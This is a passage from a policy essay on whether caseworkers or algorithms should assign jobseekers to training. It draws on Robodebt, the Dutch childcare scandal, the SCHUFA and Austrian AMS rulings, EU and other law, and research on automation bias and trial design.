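Nevada's plan for unemployment claims shows how such a role could arise. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes a report that the state wanted to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyze the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign the decision if she agreed with it. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The investigations could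 help the agency correct the tool, but they also give a busy referee a reason to sign even a bad ruling in her own name.

A right to human review does not by itself prevent this. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that European data protection law gives people this right but no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

Michigan's experience suggests that human review can help but still leave reviewers in an impossible position. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, a system for handling unemployment claims. By 2015 it had automatically flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of these accusations were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the accusations were false. Psyche's account does not establish that the two groups of claims were alike, so human involvement may not explain the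 whole difference. Fraud penalties meanwhile helped raise the agency's revenue from $3 million to $69 million. Blaming the staff for the remaining errors would have overlooked the responsibility of the managers who bought the system and kept using it.

In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four problems. These concern whether people can be blamed for a harm, whether they can explain their actions to others, whether officials answer to the public, and whether those who design and run a system accept a duty to prevent harm. A caseworker who knows the case could help with explanation by telling a client why he did not get a place. She can do little about the agency's duties to the public or its choice of system.

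It is hard to blame anyone for a single assignment, since nobody can tell whether a different one would have turned out better. But a caseworker can answer for ignoring a person's job offer or refusing to hear them, and a manager can answer for how the rule performs across thousands of people. The argument from responsibility therefore requires named people with the power to change or stop the system, and it requires a caseworker in each decision only if she has the time, information and authority to make a real difference.

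### A right to a human decision

Many governments have endorsed a right to human review of important decisions by AI, with the reviewer having the final say. According to *The right to human decision*, these governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. Shany (2023) lists broad political support, moral claims and analysis of a problem among the grounds on which new human rights have been justified. Political support can explain how a right comes to be recognised, but the moral case for the right still needs separate arguments.

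Huq examines that case and finds no general justification for the right. He first argues that when a person and a machine can do the same task, the machine will often make fewer errors, so a right to accuracy would not favour a human decision-maker. His evidence comes mainly from predictions such as those used in bail decisions. He acknowledges that most algorithms of the time found correlations rather than causes, and that someone might legitimately object to being subjected to one on a causal question. He expected that better causal methods might remove this caveat within a decade.

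Choosing a treatment requires estimating its causal effect, so Huq's argument about accuracy does not automatically apply to an employment office. The office would need evidence, from a lottery or something nearly as good, that its own rule estimates effects well. Even without that evidence, a caseworker would not be the better choice by default, since she must estimate the same effects with fewer cases to learn from.

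Some defenders of the right to a human decision say that taking part in a decision matters even if it does not change the result, because a person who cannot explain herself loses some of her self-respect or her standing as an equal citizen. Huq replies that the law often gives people no personal say. A legislature can change someone's rights without hearing from her, and defendants in criminal trials mostly speak through lawyers. He admits he has no complete answer to the claim that the state must involve people personally to have moral authority over them, but he does not find the claim compelling.

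Huq also denies that a human decision is always more respectful. Someone who asks for welfare may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a few minutes and may dislike her, so she might prefer an impersonal system. This is a good answer to the assumption that human contact is kind, but it does not show which most claimants would choose. A jobseeker who has four long meetings with the same caseworker is in a different position from one who faces a hurried official.

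The argument that someone should hear a person's reasons is harder to dismiss, because that person may have relevant information that the system lacks. Huq accepts that human review could have this benefit but thinks the new errors and expense may outweigh it. Officials' time is limited, and a safeguard can use resources that would do more good elsewhere. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would entitle a person wronged by a flawed tool to a better one.

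That may be little comfort to someone like Taylor, who needs housing before the agency has repaired its tool. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of the whole system. The two can work together, because a complaint may reveal a fault that affects many people. An agency would waste that information if it corrected only the files of those who complained.

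Huq's critics can also question whether comparing error rates captures what matters. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. This argument is most convincing when the decision itself calls for moral judgement, as with forgiveness or punishment, and less so for a choice between two computer courses, where the client mainly needs the one that works.

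Together, these arguments give a jobseeker a good claim to be heard and to get reasons she can understand, but they do not establish that the person who listens must also choose her programme. An official who can correct the record, suspend an assignment and explain the rule, rather than only express sympathy, would satisfy much of the claim.

### Being seen as fair

People's views of fairness matter to an agency even if those views are mistaken. Research on *procedural justice* suggests that people are more willing to accept decisions and obey the law when they think officials have treated them fairly, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence. Jobseekers who resent how they were assigned to a course may attend it but make little effort.

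In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tested how much human involvement people want. They asked 1,598 American online workers to each rate the same kind of procedure in three imaginary settings: police searches, school admissions and refugee placement. The procedures differed in who analysed the case and who made the decision. Participants rated their fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) before learning any outcome. The last column gives participants' average rating of how accurate each procedure would be, also out of 7.

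| Procedure | Fairness, all settings | Fairness, refugee placement | Fairness, police searches | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.51 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm advises, human always does own analysis | 5.20 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.2 |
| Algorithm advises, human sometimes does own analysis | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm only, no override | 4.64 | 4.71 | 4.50 | 4.83 |

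Participants preferred an algorithm combined with a thorough human check. They rated full automation lowest, but still above the midpoint of the scale. In the refugee setting, ratings for a human alone and an algorithm alone differed by only 0.29 points, just short of statistical significance. For police searches, there was practically no difference. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this may reflect a loss of trust in the police. People seem to judge the official they imagine in the role rather than humans in general.

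Expected accuracy explained part of the preference for the thorough combination over a human alone. It did not explain the dislike of full automation, since participants expected an algorithm alone to be about as accurate as a human alone. They may have had a moral objection to full automation or found it unfamiliar, but the ratings cannot show which. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference that the next generation will not share.

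Other research does not show a general preference for human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students considered an algorithm fairer than a human admissions committee. In a study by Nagtegaal, public employees considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks but algorithms fairer for simple ones. Choosing a programme for a jobseeker with health problems and debts might count as a complex task, while choosing who gets a reminder might count as a simple one.

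Across all settings in the experiment, participants rated a human who usually relied on the algorithm about as highly as a human working alone. An agency might therefore keep much of the public's approval by adding a reviewer who seldom looks at the cases. That reviewer might not protect anyone from a bad assignment, but could still be blamed for one. High fairness ratings are therefore weak evidence that a procedure is fair.

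The participants also had nothing at stake, because the procedure would not place any of them. The sample was 63 per cent male, and most had a degree. A refugee sent to a town far from her cousin might judge differently. She might also care more about whether anyone asked her about her cousin than about who made the decision.

### The people a better rule would have helped

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that had been very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Residents got a process they preferred, but households with bad pipes could wait longer to have the pipes dug up.

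Rejecting a better rule does the same kind of harm in an employment office. In an earlier example with 1,000 jobseekers, programmes put 88 into work with bad overrides, 12 fewer than the 100 they would have put into work by following the rule. The argument for automation is that the office is responsible for this difference. If it knows that the rule would do better and can use it, keeping the old system is also a decision, and the people it leaves out of work have as much claim on the office as anyone else.

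The net figure doesn't show that each option leaves some people without jobs they would have found under the other. Perhaps 40 people would find work only under the rule and 28 only if caseworkers could override it, so changing to the rule would help the 40 at the expense of the 28. A caseworker may be able to describe someone she thinks she saved from a useless course, while nobody can name the people who would have gained from the rule. That makes the 28 seem more real, but nobody can identify them with certainty either. If a job matters equally to everyone, it is hard to see why the smaller group should count for more.

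A jobseeker who knew nothing about her own circumstances would have reason to choose the rule, because it gives her a better chance of finding work. But people do know something about themselves. If most of the 28 are recent immigrants and the records contain few people like them, they can foresee that the rule will serve them badly, and telling them that the average jobseeker gains does not answer their objection. The office would need to know who loses as well as how many. It could improve the data, offer these clients individual decisions or give their outcomes more weight.

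The claim also depends on good evidence. A projected gain can be an artifact of the winner's curse, and a rule that improves outcomes in Flanders might not improve them in Geneva. An office that declines to automate because its only evidence is a simulation has not wronged the people who were projected to benefit. Refusing to run a fair test is harder to justify, particularly where evaluations suggest that caseworkers' choices are no better than random assignment.

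Human decisions also take time, which caseworkers could otherwise spend helping clients with applications or visiting employers. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, writes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that some people wait years for an official ruling. For them, a faster automated decision might be better even if it were no more accurate. He expects people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision where machines do better.

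That would go too far for treatment choice on current evidence, because so few trials have compared rules with caseworkers. But anyone who defends discretion for its own sake has to say how many jobs, or how much help for people in need, it is worth giving up to keep it.

### Whether the rule should bind

Rehill and Biddle consider the fully prescriptive use of causal models undesirable. They do not argue for this view at length, but their work on fairness suggests why they hold it. They regard eligibility as partly a question of justice, and when a model decides automatically, people have no chance to weigh its estimates against other considerations.

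Supporters of binding rules can accept all of this and still want caseworkers to follow the rules. A legislature could consult the public, debate the weights and decide which programmes to offer before the office assigned anyone. Binding caseworkers to the result would protect the legislature's decision from officials with other aims. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than present practice does. That is plausible for a short rule that citizens can read, but less so for a causal forest that the legislature approved without understanding.

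The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Rehill and Biddle are mainly concerned with making policy, while a binding rule applies a policy that people have already made. Their objection remains strong where an agency also lets an estimate decide the policy, for instance by closing a programme to everyone below a cut-off that no elected official has defended. It also holds when circumstances change. Until someone changes it, a rule based on last year's labour market will keep assigning people to training for jobs at a factory that has since closed, and a caseworker may hear about the closure first.

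An office could bind caseworkers to the estimated effects but let them act on facts missing from the record. A caseworker could then excuse a man from a course because he has a job offer, but could not move him to another course just because she felt it would suit him better. Facts and forecasts would sometimes be hard to separate. "He has no childcare on Tuesdays" is a fact she can check, and "he would not get much out of it" is a forecast. But "he is too depressed to sit in a classroom" is partly both, and the office would have to decide whose judgement to trust.

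## What the law requires

Two benefit scandals have shaped the debate about automated decisions in government. In Australia, an agency removed human staff from the process that raised debts against benefit recipients. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the files a model had flagged, but the authorities still ruined families.

### Debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's tax records with the income they had reported while on benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave yearly totals, so the system spread each total evenly over the year. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claim benefits in the second half, when she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits.

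The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* says the government claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people. At the peak in 2017, the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. The party cites the official inquiry's figure of A$565 million for the scheme's net cost after refunds and other expenses.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Australian prime minister's statement on the report, Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm (quoted in IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

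However, an official who applied the same averaging by hand would have produced the same false debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunals struck down the averaging in many individual cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Human review worked for the people who appealed, but the agency kept using the method on everyone else. The commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to the overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

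The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud, and sent high-scoring claims to officials for manual review without telling them why the claims had scored highly. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. The model was only part of the childcare benefits scandal, since investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

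A Dutch parliamentary committee reported on the affair in December 2020 in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Officials had demanded that parents repay large sums over small mistakes, because they read the law as allowing either the full benefit or none. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Another reviewer who read the law the same way would have changed little.

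Both scandals concerned debt or suspected fraud, where an official with the right payslips can often establish whether someone owes money. Nobody can check in this way whether a jobseeker should have had a training place. The scandals are therefore good evidence that somebody must be able to correct records and challenge the rule, but they provide little evidence about whether a caseworker chooses courses better than an algorithm.

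### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts automated decisions in Article 22. It applies when three conditions all hold:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing.
- It has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. An employment office would usually need authorisation by law, because it has no ordinary contract with jobseekers, and those who depend on it for benefits can hardly refuse consent freely.

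The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but would not disclose which factors it used or their weights. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

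The CJEU held that the score itself was a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid explaining its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

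The court set no numerical threshold for how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. The case also involved two separate organisations, whereas a caseworker and the algorithm she uses belong to the same agency. That agency could explain both the algorithm's output and her decision, so the gap in protection that worried the court is less obvious there.

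The ruling also matters for fully automated systems. A national law that authorises one must give people at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to challenge the decision. It must also require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. Under the GDPR, a parliament could therefore authorise automatic assignment with a right of appeal, without requiring a caseworker to consider every jobseeker first.

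The law sets stricter limits on sensitive data such as health, religion and ethnic origin. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. If a court treated GeoMatch's suggestions as decisions, the Dutch agency would need one of these grounds to keep using religion and ethnicity as predictors.

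### The Austrian jobseeker system in court

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, provided a test of how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to job centres. It had been developing a system called AMAS since 2016. AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age, sex, health, care duties and previous work, to predict a jobseeker's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It then put people into groups with high, medium or low prospects.

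The middle group was meant to get the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People in the low group could still get 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not expensive specialist training, as PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports. This was profiling by a risk score, which could not show whether people with middling prospects would gain most from support.

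The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority acknowledged that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but argued that these guidelines were not enforceable. It also thought that advisers with little time for each client might routinely adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December because advisers had the final say.

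The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) waited for the SCHUFA ruling and set aside the lower court's judgment two weeks later. It accepted that employment law described the AMS's task clearly enough to let it process jobseekers' data for this purpose. But it held that an adviser's final say did not take the system outside Article 22 if the score largely determined a jobseeker's group. Training and guidelines might show that the score was not the only basis for the grouping, but it could still be the decisive one.

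The ruling matters to other agencies because it applies the SCHUFA reasoning to staff who work for the organisation that runs the algorithm. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also found nothing in the employment service's governing statute authorising an automated decision of this kind. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers would use the score or what else they would consider.

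On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land describes the safeguards it relied on:

- Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects.
- They could see a detailed explanation of the grouping, and ask a designated colleague to check a result they doubted.
- Their training told them to consider facts missing from the data, such as motivation, debts and housing.
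- They had the authority, and in some circumstances a duty, to change the result, and the system could not reverse their correction.
- The AMS monitored corrections so that it could intervene if advisers routinely accepted the score.

The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was substantive and that nothing indicated they would treat the score as decisive. This is a generous reading, because the authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. Compulsory use also never began, so there was no record of how often advisers across the country would have departed from the score. The judgment lists useful safeguards for agencies but doesn't establish that they work.

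The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The AMS won the case, but it had already deleted its data and development work in autumn 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million. Its head told the press that it would not revive the system.

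### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

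Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case. An office could enrol people automatically and still comply by having a supervisor who watches the results and can intervene, though it would also have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers much of what an employment office might do. It includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, and systems that employers use to recruit or manage workers. The most relevant entry for the running example may be the one on education, which covers systems that assign people to vocational training institutions. A causal model used to assign people to a training college seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether the entry covers a model that assigns people to a job-search workshop run by the office itself.

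The migration entries include systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. GeoMatch recommends where refugees should live but does not assess their applications, so it doesn't clearly fall under these entries. A placement can still affect a family's life for years, and GeoMatch's developers or the Dutch agency might have to check whether another entry applies.

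These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in public services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, Article 22 remains the more important rule for an office in the EU. That rule may change too, since the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and other laws in November 2025, as Austria's data protection authority reported (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

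### Canada, the UK, Australia and the United States

Other countries draw the line in different places. The last column considers an office that wants to refuse training places without a caseworker.

| Country | Main approach | Could the office automate refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments grade a system's impact on four levels, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest | Probably, if it grades the effect as modest and reversible |
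| United Kingdom | Significant automated decisions are generally lawful with safeguards | Yes, but with much tighter limits if it uses sensitive data such as health |
| Australia | Individual statutes determine when a computer may decide | It depends on the statute behind the programme |
| United States | Federal guidance and separate state laws | It depends on the state and the programme |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties human involvement to the seriousness of the decision. Refusing someone a course in March might not require a human decision if they can apply again in June, but a refusal that permanently kept an older worker out of retraining might. The department itself completes the impact assessment that determines how serious a decision is, so it has some influence over which duties it faces.

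The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rule on automated decisions that the UK had inherited from the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. An agency that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act is therefore closer to automatic assignment with appeal than to a ban. It does not solve the appeals problem from the moral debate, since no human looks at the cases of people who do not object.

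In Australia, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body to audit automated decisions. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* says the government accepted both recommendations. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission also wanted agencies to tell people about automated decisions and how to challenge them. A change to the Privacy Act due to take effect on 10 December 2026 will partly achieve this by requiring organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes decisions that could significantly affect people, or contributes substantially and directly to them. This general notice would not tell a jobseeker why she did not get a place.

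In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the Australian reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of failures like Robodebt.

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. A White House memorandum of April 2025 told federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal where AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. But states run most employment services, and their laws vary. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a policy brief on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which are building frameworks that include human review and impact assessments. Spatola, a social psychologist, warns that reviewers may lose the skill that review requires. In his research,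 people who received direct answers from a system relied on it more over time, and then missed even obvious errors.

The law professor Talia Gillis observes in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* that regulators often require a human to decide but test only the algorithm for accuracy and bias. With Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, she showed in a formal model that removing a protected characteristic from an algorithm can increase the gap between groups when a biased human makes the final decision, which an audit of the algorithm alone would miss. If the algorithm's prediction no longer accounts for a client's background, a prejudiced caseworker may rely on her own assumptions about how it bears on the case.

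### Refusing a training place

Suppose an office in the EU has 40 programme places for 100 jobseekers, and its rule recommends refusing 60 of them. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if a refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect. Compulsory enrolment meets this condition more clearly, because a jobseeker who must attend or lose her benefit has a new legal duty.

Whether a refusal meets this threshold depends largely on national law. Neiling (2026), in German training slides on automated decisions, lists a public authority's legal act as a typical example to check against it. A formal refusal of something a jobseeker has applied for may well qualify. If she has no claim to a place and the office leaves her off the list, the argument that the decision qualifies has to rest on its practical consequences. The short courses in Flanders added an estimated 3.4 months of work over 30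 months, which seems at least as important to most people as the loan in the SCHUFA case. Not being sent a reminder to fill in a form would be much harder to call significant.

A refusal may affect a jobseeker considerably even if the office's rule refuses people because they are predicted to gain little. The prediction may be wrong, and a jobseeker who challenges the refusal may be disputing it. The prediction is also an average for people with the same record, and she may differ from them. And when places are scarce, the first person refused may expect to gain almost as much as the last person accepted.

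If the threshold is met, the office has to show that its caseworker really decides. After the SCHUFA and Austrian rulings, her signature will not be enough, and a high rate of agreement with the rule would count against her. But the overall rate can hide how she treats negative recommendations. Suppose she turns down 59 of the 60 people with a negative recommendation and 15 of the 40 with a positive one. A negative recommendation is then almost always final, although her overall agreement rate of 84 per cent may suggest independence. This resembles how the banks treated low credit scores.

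Agreement between the decision-maker and the rule can also overstate the rule's influence, as it would have in the Wisconsin bail trial. The office could measure that influence by withholding the rule's recommendations in a random sample of cases. The results would be better evidence of whether she "draws strongly" on the rule than the training materials and guidelines that were so important in Austria.

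A caseworker who accepts nearly all of an algorithm's recommendations without looking further probably does not count as the decision-maker, though no EU court has settled the point.

A reviewer who interviews each client and looks for facts missing from the record, but seldom finds any, has a much better claim, even if she overrides the algorithm just as rarely.

This creates a difficulty for the compromise in which caseworkers may act on facts the rule lacks, such as a job offer, but may not replace its forecast with their own. The evidence on overrides gives this compromise some support. But the rule would decide the outcome for every client without such a fact, whereas the Austrian court approved a system whose advisers could depart from the score whenever they disagreed with it. An office that gave caseworkers only the narrower power would be legally safer with a statute that explicitly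 authorised automated assignment and gave each jobseeker the right to be heard by someone who could change the result.

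## Overseeing the programme as well as the case

Giving every jobseeker a legal right to be heard by an official does not ensure that the official can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments have assumed officials can do this when most of the evidence suggests otherwise. He wants institutions to examine an algorithm before an agency uses it, and to rely less on front-line staff to catch its mistakes case by case.

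### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a result for a particular case, so an annual audit would not count.

| What the policy requires | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
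| No significant decision by "solely" automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Most high-stakes tools already have a human involved, and a nominal one may be enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | Canada's directive, manuals for American risk scores | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

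Those ingredients are the authority to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority, and often use it badly. In several experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when they were wrong. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

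Green thinks oversight fails partly because of the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. The problem is worse for a caseworker checking an estimated treatment effect, because she never finds out what the effect was.

Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing unless it is allowed to change some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

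Human oversight can also shift blame from an algorithm to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations. Green adds that even perfect overseers would not resolve the objections of people who think a tool violates their rights regardless of its accuracy.

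The evidence on overseers has become more mixed since Green wrote. The Colorado child-protection teams seem to have made better decisions with a risk score than without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on courts and concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which leaves less room for either harm or benefit. Green's first criticism is most convincing when officials have to second-guess a working forecast, and least convincing when they only have to notice a wrong record. He supports his second criticism with telling examples, but does not compare agencies that are required to have human overseers with agencies that are not.

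### Justification and approval

Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would judge trustworthiness by rigorous tests and by openness about the algorithm's code and data.

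If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm make most or all decisions, perhaps with people supervising. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. He suggests running these experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners, before anyone uses the algorithm on a real case.

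An employment office could allow more discretion for some clients than for others, since choosing between two computer courses seems to need little, while choosing for someone with health problems and debts needs more. The office would also find it harder to prove that a causal model is trustworthy than to prove that a risk score is, because it has no record of true effects to test the causal model against.

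In the next stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments that want to use surveillance technology to report on its proposed uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report in public before it votes. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they had responded, as they already do for new regulations.

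Institutions have a large advantage over caseworkers because they can compare thousands of clients. A national service could learn in one year whether a single course works, which might take a caseworker 13 years. But an agency has a reputation and a budget to protect. Australia's welfare agency, for example, kept raising Robodebt debts after tribunals had rejected its method. An agency's own justification is therefore weak evidence unless somebody independent can test it.

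Elected politicians can stop a tool that officials favour. A case study by ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, describes how a New Zealand minister, Anne Tolley, halted a risk model for child protection and released the proposal to the media with her notes on it. After a public debate about ethics, the government abandoned the model and set up teams of officials from several ministries. Tolley may have been right, but because the model was never used, nobody could find out whether it would have protected children better than the teams. Public pressure can also stop a good tool, as it did with the one used for Flint's water pipes.

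These cases suggest dividing the work. Voters and their representatives are well placed to decide what a programme is for, whose gains should count for more and which uses are unacceptable. Judging whether a course raises employment by two percentage points or ten requires an independent evaluator with good data.

Neither group helps a woman the office has just refused a place because her diploma is missing from the database. Green rightly says that a right to later review burdens the person already harmed and can be slow. But his two stages offer her no other remedy, so an agency that adopted his proposal would still need someone to correct her case.

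### Measuring the rule while the office uses it

The most informative check is a trial that compares the rule alone, caseworkers alone, and caseworkers who see the rule's recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this three-way comparison for bail without letting an algorithm decide any real case. Their method does not work for training courses, so an employment service would have to let the rule decide for some clients, or estimate the rule's performance from course places assigned by lottery.

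If clients do better under the rule alone than under caseworkers who can override it, the overrides are doing harm. If clients do no better when caseworkers get recommendations than when they don't, the recommendations aren't helping, perhaps because caseworkers don't read them. Neither the Swiss trial nor the Michigan pilot had all three groups.

Such a trial has to be large. If about half of clients find work whatever the office does, the service would need about 4,400 clients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. Randomising caseworkers rather than clients, as the Swiss trial did, would require more clients. Each group would also need its own share of the places, or one group could gain by taking places from another.

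The trial should last long enough for habits to settle, since the Swiss caseworkers lost interest in the predictions over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people encounter an algorithm repeatedly.

Once the trial is over, the service can keep measuring the effects by giving out a small share of places at random. A region with 20,000 new jobseekers a year and 8,000 places could put 2,000 of the jobseekers into a lottery for 800 places and let the rule assign the other 7,200 places. If the course raises the chance of work by 15 percentage points for the people the rule would choose and by 10 for the average jobseeker, the lottery would lead to 40 fewer jobs a year than the 1,200 the rule would have produced with all the places.

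In return, the region could estimate the average effect of the course each year to within about 4.5 points either way. It would need between two and three years of lotteries to have a good chance of confirming that the people the rule ranks highest gain more than the rest. Running the lottery only among people close to the cut-off, as Kentucky did, would lose fewer jobs. But it would measure the effect only for those people, so the region might not notice if the rule had stopped working for everyone else.

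New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has used experiments and evaluations to decide which services to keep. Its *Effectiveness of contracted case management services* (2018) reports on a randomised trial that compared outside contractors with the ministry's own case managers. *Intensive Client Support (ICS) service* describes a three-year trial in which some long-term claimants got a case manager with fewer clients. According to its *Evaluation of cost-effectiveness of intensive case management services*, the ministry expanded intensive support for the entrenched unemployed and ended it for "early entrants to unemployment", for whom it made no difference. The ministry also developed a model to place people in the service most likely to benefit them.

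These trials tested services rather than assignment rules, but a ministry that already randomises could test a rule the same way. The Ministry of Social Development also acknowledges that judging a service only by welfare costs and benefits is narrow, a limitation that more randomisation would not remove.

### What an override log can show

An override log records what the rule recommended, what the caseworker chose and why, and what happened to the client afterwards. It can show that one office overrides the rule five times as often as another, or that caseworkers take more people from one language group off a course. Green recommends tracking overrides in this way to detect racial disparities. GeoMatch's developers reportedly keep such a record.

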